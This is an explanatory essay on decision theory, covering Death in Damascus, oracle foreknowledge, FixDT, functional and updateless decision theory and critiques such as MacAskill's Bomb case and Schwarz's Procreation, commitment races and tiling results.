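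Soares and Levinstein consider a version in which the agent is already in Damascus and must pay to flee to Aleppo. Suppose living is worth $1,000 to her, the ticket costs $1, and c is her credence that Death is in Aleppo. Under CDT, staying is then worth $1,000c and fleeing is worth $1,000(1 − c) − $1. These are equal when c is 49.95%, so deliberational CDT leaves her almost evenly divided between staying and fleeing, and allows her to buy the ticket.

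FDT recommends staying. If she imagines her decision function returning "flee", Death's prediction changes too, and she dies in Aleppo having spent a dollar. If it returns "stay", she dies in Damascus and keeps the dollar. EDT gives the same answer. The dollar hardly matters to someone about to die, but the case shows that FDT stops her from paying for an escape that a predictor has foreseen. FDT can still recommend paying for the coin, because a coin toss that Death cannot foresee improves her chances of survival.

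### Told that you will take the dollar

Death doesn't tell the agent his prediction, but Gallow also considers an oracle who tells the agent what she will choose. She can take either $1 or $100, and before she decides, the oracle tells her that she will take the $1.

Gallow says she should take the $100. If the oracle is right, she won't, but he sees no reason why this should change what is rational. People sometimes knowingly act against their better judgement, as when somebody lights a cigarette he thinks he shouldn't smoke. Knowing that he will smoke it doesn't make smoking it a good idea. Similarly, if the agent takes the $1, an oracle could have known in advance that she would choose badly.

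The agent's deliberation also gives her evidence about the oracle. As she considers the two sums, she should become inclined to take the $100, more confident that she will take it, and therefore less confident in the announcement. By the time she reaches for the money, she should think that the oracle was wrong or that she has misremembered what it told her. Gallow gives her this advice whether or not the oracle is right, though if the oracle is right, she will not follow it.

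She may not even have to believe the oracle at first. Suppose, for illustration, that she would ordinarily take the smaller sum one time in 1,000, and that the oracle is wrong one time in 100. A true announcement that she will take the $1 then has a probability of 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099, and a false one has a probability of 0.999 × 0.01 = 0.00999. If she hears the announcement, she should think it is about 91% likely to be false. She would expect to take the $1 only if the oracle were much more reliable, or if she thought herself more likely to take the smaller sum in the first place.

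However confident she is, CDT gives the same verdict as Gallow, because taking the $100 would get her $100 in every situation she considers possible. EDT does too, unless she is completely certain that she will take the $1, in which case it cannot compare the two options.

### A medical result from the future

Stern (2021), in *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice*, takes a very different view of foreknowledge. Like Hitchcock, he works with causal models and treats an agent's option as an intervention. In ordinary cases, an intervention gives the agent no evidence about things it does not cause, so an interventionist can recommend smoking when a gene, rather than smoking, causes the cancer.

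Stern, in *The Chances of Choices*, warns that this need not hold once the agent has evidence about a later event. He illustrates the general point elsewhere with Fiona, who eats lunch and dinner at different restaurants and then gets food poisoning. The restaurants have separate suppliers, so she could ordinarily learn nothing about one meal from the other. But now that she is ill, learning that lunch was safe gives her reason to suspect dinner. In the same way, anyone who already knows that an effect has occurred, or will occur, can treat evidence about one of its two possible causes as evidence about the other.

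In Stern's own smoking case, smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs. The agent would enjoy smoking but would hate to get cancer. Before she decides, an oracle shows her a future medical test result revealing that her lungs will blacken. Stern thinks she should smoke, and Gallow quotes him as asking, "Why not savor the pleasures of the cigarette?"

Gallow replies that if nothing else is likely to blacken her lungs, this is no different from the prophecy about the $1. If she smokes and gets cancer, smoking killed her. If she decides not to smoke, she gains evidence that the test result was false or misleading, so she should stop taking it for granted. An agent who would refuse to smoke after seeing such a result could never see a true one, unless her lungs blackened for some other reason.

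Stern also considers a version in which the agent may have a rare genetic condition that blackens the lungs whether or not she smokes. She can then refuse to smoke without doubting the oracle, because she can conclude that she has the condition. Suppose smoking is worth 10 to her and black lungs −100. Suppose also that 1% of people have the condition, that smoking always blackens the lungs, and that the oracle's report is certainly true.

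| What actually happens | Value of smoking | Value of not smoking |
|---|---|---|
| She smokes | −90 | −1 |
| She does not smoke | −90 | −100 |

The −1 is there because a smoker has only a 1% chance of having the condition, so if she had not smoked, her lungs would almost certainly have stayed clear. If s is her credence that she will smoke, not smoking is worth −100 + 99s. CDT recommends not smoking if s is above about 10%, and smoking if it is below. As in Death in Damascus, CDT recommends against whichever act she is confident she will perform. EDT recommends smoking, because a smoker with black lungs is better off than a non-smoker with black lungs.

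### Stern's rule and the options it excludes

Stern wants a causal theory that recommends smoking here. On Gallow's account, Stern's rule has the agent start from her ordinary evidence and consider what would happen if she performed each act *while the foreknowledge stayed true*. She holds her black lungs fixed, so smoking is worth −90 and not smoking is worth −100, whatever she expects to do. For the soldier with the good news, the same rule holds his survival fixed and recommends keeping his savings. The rule therefore gives stable advice, but it assumes that the agent can do nothing about the event the oracle has announced.

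The rule has trouble when an agent's foreknowledge is about her own choice. Suppose the oracle correctly announces that she will take the $100. To find the value of taking the $1, she must imagine taking only the $1 while still taking the $100, which is impossible. If the rule therefore assigns no value to taking the $1, it cannot explain why taking the $100 is better.

Gallow tries to repair this by having her first suppose that the foreknowledge is true, and then suppose that she takes the $1. The second step undoes the supposition that she takes the $100. But she can also infer from the announcement that she will be $100 richer in ten minutes. If that conclusion counts as foreknowledge, supposing that she takes the $1 does not undo it. In that case, she supposes that she takes the $1 and still becomes $100 richer, so the rule permits her to take either sum.

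She could avoid this by holding fixed only what the oracle explicitly told her. The $1 is then worth $1 and the $100 is worth $100, as they should be. But if the oracle had told her only that she would be $100 richer in ten minutes, this narrower rule would again permit her to take the $1. Gallow thinks this is bad advice even if she never acts on it. The objection is strong because the two announcements give her the same information about what she will do, so they shouldn't lead to different advice.

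### Can you deliberate about what you already know?

Gallow's advice assumes that the agent can reconsider which sum to take. Fernandes (2018), in *Freedom, self-prediction, and the possibility of time travel*, argues that a rational agent sometimes can't. She defends an *ignorance condition*, under which people can't reasonably deliberate about whether to do something if they are already certain whether they will do it, unless that certainty comes from their own decision.

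Fernandes gives two reasons for the condition. Deliberation settles what a person will do, so that she can plan around it, and it also lets her find out what she will do. A woman who is already certain that she will take up strength training has nothing left to settle or find out by deliberating about it. This certainty is practical, like that of someone who leaves a bag in a conference room and takes for granted that the room will still be there after lunch.

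Fernandes applies this to Tim's plan to kill his grandfather. Tim remembers his grandfather as an old man and could bring photographs, family letters and newspaper clippings. If he follows this evidence, he will be certain that he will fail, so he can't reasonably deliberate about killing his grandfather. He may still be able to deliberate about meeting him, or even about pulling the trigger of a loaded gun. Fernandes therefore thinks Tim's freedom is limited in a way that Lewis overlooked, whatever physical abilities Tim has.

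If Tim is certain that young Maurice, who is standing nearby, will grow up to be his grandfather's business partner, he can't reasonably deliberate about killing Maurice either. So the problem doesn't depend on the contradiction in killing one's own grandfather. It also arises when the traveller succeeds. Fernandes imagines a traveller named Tam who finds her young grandfather ill and wonders whether to save him. Since Tam already knows that he will live, she can't reasonably deliberate about whether he survives, even though she then buys the medicine.

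Tam's position is close to the soldier's. The soldier can deliberate about whether to buy armour, because he doesn't know whether he will buy it. But he wanted the armour in order to survive, and if he is certain that he will survive, the ignorance condition stops him from deliberating about whether to survive. This may explain why he feels that nothing is at stake, but the armour may still be what saves him, just as Tam's medicine may be what saves her grandfather.

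Fernandes also uses the condition to defend time travel and backward causation. In her example, a man believes that a ritual he performs while waiting for a train causes it to have left the previous station on time. A critic proposes to find out when the train left and then perform the ritual only if it left late. Critics use this strategy, called *bilking*, to argue that an earlier effect must be unknowable before its later cause. Fernandes replies that if the correlation is reliable, evidence about when the train left is also evidence about whether the ritual will happen. A rational agent who has that evidence won't deliberate about doing the opposite. For the same reason, somebody who reads a true and complete account of her own life would not keep trying to prove it wrong. Rational time travellers would not keep trying to kill their grandfathers, so there would rarely be long runs of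 coincidences, such as jammed guns and slips on banana skins, that make them fail.

This reply covers only agents who trust their evidence. It helps less with the $1 case, where the agent should question whether her evidence is reliable. If she has overwhelming reason to believe the oracle, Fernandes's condition implies that she can't reasonably deliberate about taking the $100. Gallow would presumably answer that being unable to deliberate well doesn't excuse taking the $1. The two views are compatible if Fernandes's describes when deliberation makes sense and Gallow's describes which act is better.

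### Futures that an agent could be told about

If an agent always maximises expected utility, some announcements about her future cannot be true if she believes them. The *Principle of Satisfying Foreknowledge*, proposed in 2025, makes this precise for CDT. Suppose the agent knows that she will perform a certain act and that it will have a certain outcome. If another act looked better to her, she would perform that one instead, and what she supposedly knew would be false. She can therefore know her act and its outcome in advance only if no other act looks better to her.

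An example with three boxes illustrates the principle. If two are empty and one contains $100, the agent can't know in advance that she will open the first box and find it empty. If she knew it was empty, each of the others would have a 50% chance of containing the money, so she would open one of them instead. But if one of the other boxes contains a bomb and the other contains the $100, she can know that she will open the empty box because she would not risk the bomb, so the future she knows about need not be the best one available.

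| Case | What an oracle announces | Would another act look better? | Could she know it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 or $100 | She will take the $1 | Yes | No |
| $1 or $100 | She will take the $100 | No | Yes |
| Death in Damascus | Either city | Yes | No |
| Cake in Damascus | Either city | No | Yes |
| CHOOSING THE CHANCES | Either coin, landing tails | Yes | No |

Death can still know where the agent will go, provided that he doesn't tell her. If he tells her, she has a reason to go elsewhere. The principle limits only what she herself can know about her future.

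The argument assumes that the agent will follow CDT. Gallow's agent who takes the $1 against her better judgement does not reliably follow CDT, so an oracle could truthfully tell her what she will do. The principle is also slightly too strict, because it rules out futures where another act would be *equally* good. An agent who is indifferent between two identical apples can still take the one she has been told she will take.

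More importantly, the principle doesn't determine which of several permissible futures she should want. If the cake in Aleppo is twice as good, an oracle could still truthfully announce that she will go to Damascus, and she would have no reason to deviate.

### Choosing among beliefs that make themselves true

*Fixed-point decision theory*, or FixDT, which Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and others developed, gives her a way to choose. In the usual theories, an agent begins with probabilities and then selects an act. In FixDT, she begins with a view about how her beliefs affect the world. For each set of probabilities that she might adopt, this view specifies what the probabilities would be if she adopted it. She must then satisfy two requirements:

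1. She may adopt only a set of probabilities that would be correct if she adopted it. This is a fixed point, like a consistent history in a time loop.
2. Among the sets that pass this test, she adopts the one with the highest expected utility.

The theory doesn't need to treat acts separately from beliefs. Suppose an agent finds that her arm goes up whenever she believes it will go up, and down whenever she believes it will go down. Either belief would be true if she held it, so she adopts the one she prefers, and her arm moves accordingly.

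A case from the philosopher Hilary Greaves shows why this is more than wishful thinking. Bob wants to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. If he is 30% confident, his chance is 30%, and if he is certain, he will make it. Any level of confidence would be accurate, so he can't choose between them on evidence alone. Under FixDT, he should be certain, because that is the accurate belief with the best result. If his chance were 30% whatever he believed, certainty would be inaccurate and FixDT would rule it out.

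The case of the unequal cakes is similar. If the agent's belief that she will go to a city makes her go there, then "I will go to Aleppo and find a cake" and "I will go to Damascus and find a cake" would each come true if she believed it. FixDT recommends Aleppo, where the cake is larger, regardless of where she first expected to go. CDT recommended the smaller cake because its recommendation depended on that expectation.

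Sometimes no belief passes the test. Suppose the agent facing Death always goes to the city she thinks she is less likely to visit, and goes to Damascus if she thinks the two are equally likely. If her credence in Aleppo is below 50%, she will certainly go there, and if it is 50% or above, she will certainly go to Damascus. So no credence is correct, just as no message was consistent for the computer that always sends back the opposite digit.

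FixDT avoids this by requiring her to think that small changes in her beliefs have only small effects on the world. A theorem then guarantees at least one fixed point. For instance, her chance of going to Aleppo might fall steeply but smoothly from 100% to 0% as her credence that she will go there passes 50%, so that a credence of 50% would be correct. Deliberational CDT also stops at 50%. The requirement is somewhat artificial if she really does switch abruptly, but its defenders say it reflects how imprecisely she knows herself and needn't describe how she actually behaves.

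The result depends on how her beliefs affect what she does. If she does whatever she believes she will do, three beliefs pass the test: "I will go to Aleppo and die", "I will go to Damascus and die", and "I will pay for the coin and have an even chance of living". The third is the best, so FixDT recommends paying, as FDT does.

Some fixed points are also easier to find than others. A fixed point is *stable* if an agent whose belief is slightly wrong gets results that bring the belief closer to being right, and *unstable* if the results push it further away. With equal cakes and gradual deliberation, being certain of either city is stable, while being evenly divided is unstable. An agent who learns from experience can find a stable fixed point if her belief is roughly right, but she might never confirm that an unstable one exists, because she would first have to adopt exactly the right belief.

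This is a reason to choose only among stable fixed points, though it means ignoring an unstable one even if it has the best result. The restriction may not be necessary, because an agent who notices that her beliefs move up from 51% and down from 49% can infer that there is a fixed point between them and try to adopt it deliberately.

### Agents that predict themselves

Price held that a deliberating agent has no credence about what she will do, and Fernandes holds that she must at least not be certain. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) developed a mathematical theory of learning agents that continually predict their own actions. Such an agent considers possible universes that contain both itself and its surroundings, and updates its beliefs about them, whereas standard theories of learning treat an agent as separate from the world it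 predicts.

Such an agent can treat its own action as evidence about others. In the *twin prisoner's dilemma*, two identical copies of an agent must each cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. CDT recommends defecting, because neither copy's action affects the other's. An agent that predicts itself and its copy together expects them to act alike, so it cooperates. Meulemans and colleagues describe this as reasoning in line with EDT.

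They also define new kinds of equilibrium to replace the usual one, in which each agent treats the others' behaviour as independent of its own choice. In a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, each agent's policy is the best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about itself and about how its actions correlate with those of others. They prove that their agents approach such an equilibrium if the agents consider the true universe possible. They then construct agents that meet this condition while considering every universe a computer could simulate.

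An agent of this kind facing Death would take its own journey to Aleppo as evidence that Death was there, and would pay for the coin. But the theory doesn't refute a causal theorist who also predicts her own choices. She could agree that the copies will act alike, or that Death will be wherever she goes, and still deny that this correlation should count in favour of an act. Meulemans and colleagues argue that taking account of such similarities is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts. A causal theorist can accept their convergence result, which shows that agents who reason this way can form accurate expectations of themselves and one another.

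## A bomb in plain sight and the costs of not updating

When both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent, an agent who follows functional or updateless decision theory (FDT or UDT) leaves behind $1,000 that she can see, because that was the best policy before she looked. The same reasoning can lead to her death in Bomb, a case from William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019).

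An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb, and taking Left means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated her to see which box she would take, and put the bomb in Left only if the simulation took Right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Before dying, the predictor wrote a note explaining that the forecast was Right and that Left therefore contains the bomb. The agent has a happy life. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

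MacAskill does not specify whether the simulated agent also saw a bomb. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) resolves this by having the predictor forecast what the agent would do if she saw one, and this is the version that is a problem for FDT.

### What each choice costs

Suppose dying would be as bad for her as losing $10 million. If her policy is to take Left on seeing a bomb, she will see one only if the predictor was wrong, so her expected loss before she looks is $10 million divided by a trillion trillion. If her policy is to take Right, Left will almost certainly contain a bomb, and she will pay $100 to avoid it.

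| What she does if she sees a bomb | Expected loss before she looks | Loss once she has seen the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Left | Less than a trillionth of a cent | $10,000,000 |
| Takes Right | Almost exactly $100 | $100 |

FDT and UDT go by the middle column and recommend Left, while CDT and EDT go by the last column and recommend Right. Before she looks, Right is the better policy only if dying is worse for her than losing $100 trillion trillion. Out of a trillion trillion agents who would take Left, about one burns to death and the others save $100 each, but every agent who sees the bomb and takes Left burns to death.

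MacAskill thinks this is fatal to FDT because it violates a principle he calls *Guaranteed Payoffs*. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what each act would lead to should choose the act with the best result. She doesn't need expected utility, because she has only one outcome to consider for each act. MacAskill replies to the objection that nobody should be completely certain of anything they observe by saying that a similar principle would cover agents who are nearly certain.

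In a reply posted under the critique, Abram Demski judges the choice by the probabilities that define the problem, which make an agent who would take Left almost certain to save $100. He compares an agent who sees the bomb to a gambler who has just lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one in her favour. Her loss does not show that the bet was foolish. The comparison works for the policy of taking Left, but less well for the act of taking Left after seeing the bomb, because the gambler can no longer change her bet, while the agent can still pay $100 and live.

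Demski also thinks that a decision problem should include a definite way of putting agents into it. If MacAskill had described only a bomb and a $100 charge, with no predictor, FDT would agree with CDT and EDT. But MacAskill included the predictor's error rate, so Demski thinks it is fair to count the cases with no bomb.

The error rate is hard to believe. Suppose the agent began with a one-in-a-million suspicion that the predictor was a fraud who placed the bomb by tossing a coin. If she is someone who would take Left, then on seeing the bomb she should think fraud about 500 quadrillion times more likely than a genuine error. Yet with these figures FDT still recommends Left, even though she would be almost sure that the predictor was a fraud. The suspicion gives her one chance in two million of seeing a bomb, which raises the expected loss from a policy of taking Left to only about $5. FDT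 would recommend Right only if dying were worse for her than losing about $200 million.

She might be the simulation. When the boxes were transparent and full of money, this possibility led even a causal theorist to leave the $1,000. Here, if she thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the original, taking Left has a 50% chance of saving the original person $100 and a 50% chance of killing her, so she should take Right. A defender of FDT can answer that even odds are wrong for someone who would take Left, because originals with that policy almost never see a bomb.

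Another reply under the critique objects that UDT can't represent an agent who cares only about herself, and not about her copies, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent. Such an agent can reason that if she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter to her, and if she is real, she should avoid the bomb. She would still have wanted to bind herself to Left before she looked. But if she didn't bind herself, it is hard to explain why she should now act as though she had.

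### Situations the agent knows she is not in

Wolfgang Schwarz, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper on FDT for a philosophy journal, makes a more general complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*. In his case of the $1 blackmailer, FDT recommends that the victim refuse, because a blackmailer who could predict her refusal would probably have left her alone. Schwarz replies that the blackmailer has already approached her, so she can no longer avoid being blackmailed. Refusing is an advantage only in situations where nobody blackmails her and she therefore has no demand to refuse.

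One of Schwarz's readers answered that followers of FDT rarely face this choice, so they do better overall. Schwarz accepts that selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population. But he prefers to test a theory on a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them. He thinks selfish followers of CDT generally do better on that test, though he admits he can't prove it's the right one.

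Another reader passed on to Schwarz a different defence, that the victim shouldn't assume she is real. The blackmailer has to consider what a hypothetical victim would do, and that victim would reason just as she does. If she refuses, she is probably the hypothetical one. Schwarz replies that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. The defence explains how a refusal that never happens can affect the blackmailer's decision. But it gives the victim a reason to doubt that she is real only if thinking about a person can create someone with that person's experiences.

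Schwarz's most awkward case for FDT is Procreation. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So FDT recommends having children.

Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to him, a miserable one 40 and never existing 0. Suppose also that there is a 90% chance that his father followed FDT, and that a father who didn't follow FDT would have had him anyway. By FDT's calculation, having children is then worth 40. Having none is worth only 0.1 × 100 = 10, because there is a 90% chance that he would never have been born. But he knows he was born, so he could have the happy life by having no children.

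One of Schwarz's readers objected that the case leads to an endless regress, because the father would need the same reason as the son for having children, and so would every ancestor before him. Some ancestor must have had another reason. This would be a good objection if the case required every generation to face the same choice, but Schwarz requires only a significant chance that the father faced it. Schwarz can't see even a statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here. Demski's standard doesn't clearly help either, because it requires a way of putting agents into the problem, and here that depends on what their fathers did.

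Both critics think people can get most of FDT's benefits by other means, and neither of their proposals would make anyone take Left in Bomb. Schwarz would build an agent that follows CDT but cares about others and is too proud to give in to blackmailers, so that refusing to pay would serve its own aims. MacAskill suggests applying CDT to characters as well as acts, so that it can be right to become a person who cooperates even when a particular act of cooperation is a mistake.

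### If a function had returned something else

Yudkowsky and Soares admit they have no general account of what would follow if the agent's decision function returned a different output. Schwarz explains why such an account may be hard to give.

Mathematicians often refute a false claim by supposing it and accepting whatever follows, including contradictions. If the agent reasoned this way after supposing that FDT recommends two boxes, she would conclude both that the second box is empty and that it contains a million, and every act would seem to have every possible result.

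To avoid this, she has to stop drawing conclusions at some point. But she presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that her supposition is false. Her credences then break the laws of probability, which require her to be certain of whatever follows from something she is certain of. Schwarz points out that Joyce's theorem, which Yudkowsky and Soares use to defend FDT, assumes coherent probabilities.

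If she imagines FDT recommending a different act in Newcomb's problem, she also has to decide whether its recommendation in an unrelated problem would change. If it would, she might choose an act in Newcomb's problem because of the benefits of a different act in the unrelated one.

MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about which function a physical system computes. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The two calculators compute the same function if the foreign sign means "positive", but different functions if it means "negative". What the sign means depends on how people read the display, so whether a predictor has run the agent's decision function may also depend on interpretation.

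*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) answers that one-boxing must be correct if there is subjunctive dependence between the agent and the predictor. But the critics question whether anyone can say when such dependence exists. Demski calls this difficulty grave, but he doesn't think other theories escape it. A causal theorist who describes the world by mathematical laws must also consider what would happen if a calculation came out differently. Demski can partly answer the worry about incoherent credences with *logical induction*, a method that assigns sensible probabilities to mathematical statements without requiring the agent to be certain of everything that follows from what it knows. But logical induction does not provide the "what if" reasoning that FDT needs.

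Bomb does not depend on this dispute, because an agent can compare her two policies using the probabilities she held before looking, as in the table, without supposing that any mathematical statement is false. Someone who solved the problem of impossible suppositions would still have to defend taking the bomb.

### Which beliefs to start from

UDT lets an agent act on what she learns. MacAskill describes someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus. He suggests that she should choose avocado if judged by her original beliefs. Demski answers that the best policy by those beliefs was to choose whichever she turned out to like, so she should choose hummus.

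Yudkowsky makes a similar point in a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He says that learning, for an updateless agent, means responding to new information as her past self would have wanted, so she never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agrees but thinks her past self still has the difficult task of deciding which later information her acts should depend on. If they depend on too little, she will respond badly to surprises, and if they depend on too much, other agents can exploit her. No single rule works for every agent, because the answer depends on the beliefs she starts with.

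A version of the counterfactual mugging in Demski, Hsia and Rapoport's *Understanding Trust* (2025) shows how much the details matter. The predictor now asks the agent for $10 if a coin lands heads, and gives her $100 on tails if she would have paid on heads. Every possible bias of the coin is equally likely, and she watches some practice tosses first. The arrangement is worth accepting if the chance of heads is below 10/11. If ten practice tosses all land heads, she should put the chance of heads at 11/12, which is slightly too high for her to accept.

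UDT's recommendation then depends on what the predictor considers when the coin lands tails. If the predictor considers what she would have done after those same ten heads, she should refuse. But the predictor might instead consider every series of practice tosses she could have seen, and give her the $100 with a probability equal to her overall chance of paying. In that case she should pay, as though the coin were fair.

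Her own reasoning creates a harder problem. Instead of tossing a coin, the predictor could use a distant digit of pi that she has not yet calculated. If she treats the digit like a coin, she should go by what she believed before calculating it. But Demski and colleagues point out that, for agents that use logical induction, beliefs can be almost anything when reasoning has hardly begun. A policy that is best by those beliefs may therefore be very poor.

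One of Soto's readers suggests a compromise in which the agent updates on the results of her own calculations but not on what she observes. She would lose money in the case with the digit of pi, but she would never have a reason to avoid thinking. Soto doubts that calculating and observing can be sharply distinguished. He also worries that agents who don't accept the compromise could take advantage of those who do.

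### Racing to commit

How much to learn becomes a more urgent question when other agents are making plans too. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or go straight. The figures here are illustrative.

| | The other swerves | The other goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| She swerves | 0 | −10 |
| She goes straight | 10 | −100 |

A driver who waits to see what the other does will swerve if the other has committed to going straight. Knowing this, the other driver commits, and the one who waits gets −10. She might do better by committing first. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that the other will respond by swerving, committing is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1. But if both drivers reason this way, both commit and each gets −100.

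Soto calls this a *commitment race*. Each driver has a reason to commit before she has thought much about the other, because further thought might persuade her to give way. So she may settle on a policy when she understands the situation least.

A reader proposed that an updateless driver should not simply swerve for a bully. With these payoffs, if she goes straight more than one time in eleven, the bully's average payoff falls below the zero that each driver would get if both swerved. Soto shares the intuition but asks why the bully would accept the driver's idea of fairness, since the bully might have a different one and be just as willing to punish her for hers.

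Soto's post is mainly about the hope that superintelligent AI systems will avoid such conflicts simply by being updateless. Yudkowsky is more optimistic, but Soto thinks greater intelligence may not help enough. Getting better at Go makes it easier to beat a human, but not a copy of yourself. Similarly, agents who get better at cooperating may also get better at cheating one another. Another commenter thinks people want something from decision theory that it can provide only when there is a single agent. Soto largely agrees, though he thinks practical remedies might greatly reduce the problem.

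### Predictors who are not good enough

A policy of giving something up helps an agent only if somebody predicts it well enough, and the accuracy required depends on the stakes. With transparent boxes, leaving the $1,000 is the better policy as long as the predictor is right slightly more than half the time. In Bomb, if dying is as bad as losing $10 million, taking Left is the better policy only if the predictor errs less than about once in 100,000 cases. In Schwarz's blackmail case, if exposure would cost the victim $1,000,000, refusing to pay $1 is the better policy only if the blackmailer misjudges fewer than about one victim in a million. Few real blackmailers are that accurate, so followers of FDT would usually pay the dollar too.

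*One Doubt About Timeless Decision Theories* adds that a predictor's accuracy will probably vary between kinds of agent. An agent who hears that a predictor is right 99% of the time would then still need to know how often it is right about agents like her. Predicting an agent also has to be worth the effort. One of Soto's readers notes that anyone simulating an agent would spend less than the $1,000 at stake, and that the agent can make the task harder by basing her choice on obscure details of her past.

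The method of prediction also matters. MacAskill imagines a predictor who has noticed that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. If the predictor fills the box for a Scot on that basis, nobody has modelled her reasoning, so FDT would seem to treat the connection as a mere correlation and recommend taking both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of FDT's appeal, because the argument for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked. Demski is not sure that one-boxing is right when the method is so crude, and an agent who leaves $1,000 behind because of her nationality seems to be managing the news.

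### Causal reasoning about policies

In *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action*, Barnett tries to keep the benefits of choosing policies without FDT's impossible suppositions. Barnett thinks CDT is right that only causal influence matters, but wrong about problems with predictors and simulations. Barnett's proposed replacement is *policy-based causal decision theory* (PCDT).

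Barnett represents a decision with a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. In Newcomb's problem, no arrow runs from the agent's act to the prediction, so ordinary CDT recommends taking both boxes. PCDT adds her policy to the graph. If the policy influences both the prediction and the act, a different policy would change both by ordinary causation, so she takes one box. She only has to suppose that she has a different policy, which could have been true. Schwarz had asked why Yudkowsky and Soares did not use a supposition of this kind.

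The drawback is that the policy must exist before the prediction, because it helps cause the prediction. A causal theorist can object that an agent choosing now cannot affect a policy she already had yesterday, so PCDT has her imagine changing the past. Barnett devotes part of the thesis to what a policy is and when it exists.

PCDT also doesn't allow the agent to condition on certain observations, so it seems to recommend Left in Bomb, as FDT does. Barnett argues that this restriction is a virtue when an agent needs to give others reliable assurances, as the hitchhiker in the desert did. That is a good reason for the hitchhiker to pay her driver, but it doesn't apply in Bomb, because MacAskill's agent is alone in the universe and has nobody left to reassure.

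### Rules that an agent would not want to change

Demski and colleagues try to support UDT in another way, by showing that its followers would have no reason to abandon it. They say that a decision rule *tiles* if an agent who follows it never wants her later self to follow a different one. CDT does not tile, because a CDT agent who expects to meet Newcomb's predictor would pay to become a one-boxer first.

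They study two versions of UDT. In the later one, UDT 1.1, the agent chooses her whole policy at once. In the earlier one, UDT 1.0, she chooses a response to each observation separately, still using the probabilities she began with, and her choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose she must press a red or green button twice, with her memory of the first press erased in between. She gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If she is more than two-thirds confident that her other press will be red, whatever she does this time, she presses red and gets only $5.

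The proof for UDT 1.1 assumes that the world is *fair*, meaning that an agent's results depend on how she behaves and not on how she reaches her decisions. Any policy that includes rewriting herself then has an equivalent that produces the same behaviour without the rewriting. The two are worth the same, so she never strictly prefers to rewrite herself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because no realistic agent could work out its response to everything in advance. They want an agent to be able to trust its later self without knowing exactly what that self will do.

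Their main result for UDT 1.0 allows for this, but it needs five assumptions:

- Each act of self-modification changes exactly one response and cannot lead to further modifications.
- Forcing a response is worth exactly as much as pretending to force it when the agent would respond that way anyway.
- The agent expects the choices that come out of her own maximising to be at least as good as the best pair of responses she could pick now.
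- Her best response to one observation stays the best when she also takes account of her best response to another.
- She knows that she will follow UDT 1.0, though not which acts it will lead to.

Given these assumptions, she never strictly prefers to modify herself. Demski and colleagues describe their results as sketches and are frank about the third assumption, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* proposes to weaken this assumption, so that the agent may underestimate her later choices as long as the average shortfall disappears as she learns. According to *Abram Demski*, a profile published by the research programme MATS, Demski has since given priority to the question of when one reasoner that does update should trust another.

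The results also assume that the agent judges every modification by the probabilities she started with. If those were poor, she will see no reason to change the poor policy they led to. In Bomb, an agent who follows UDT and sees the bomb in Left would not want to become someone who pays the $100, because by her original probabilities that change would almost certainly have cost her money. MacAskill could accept all these theorems and still say that she should take Right.
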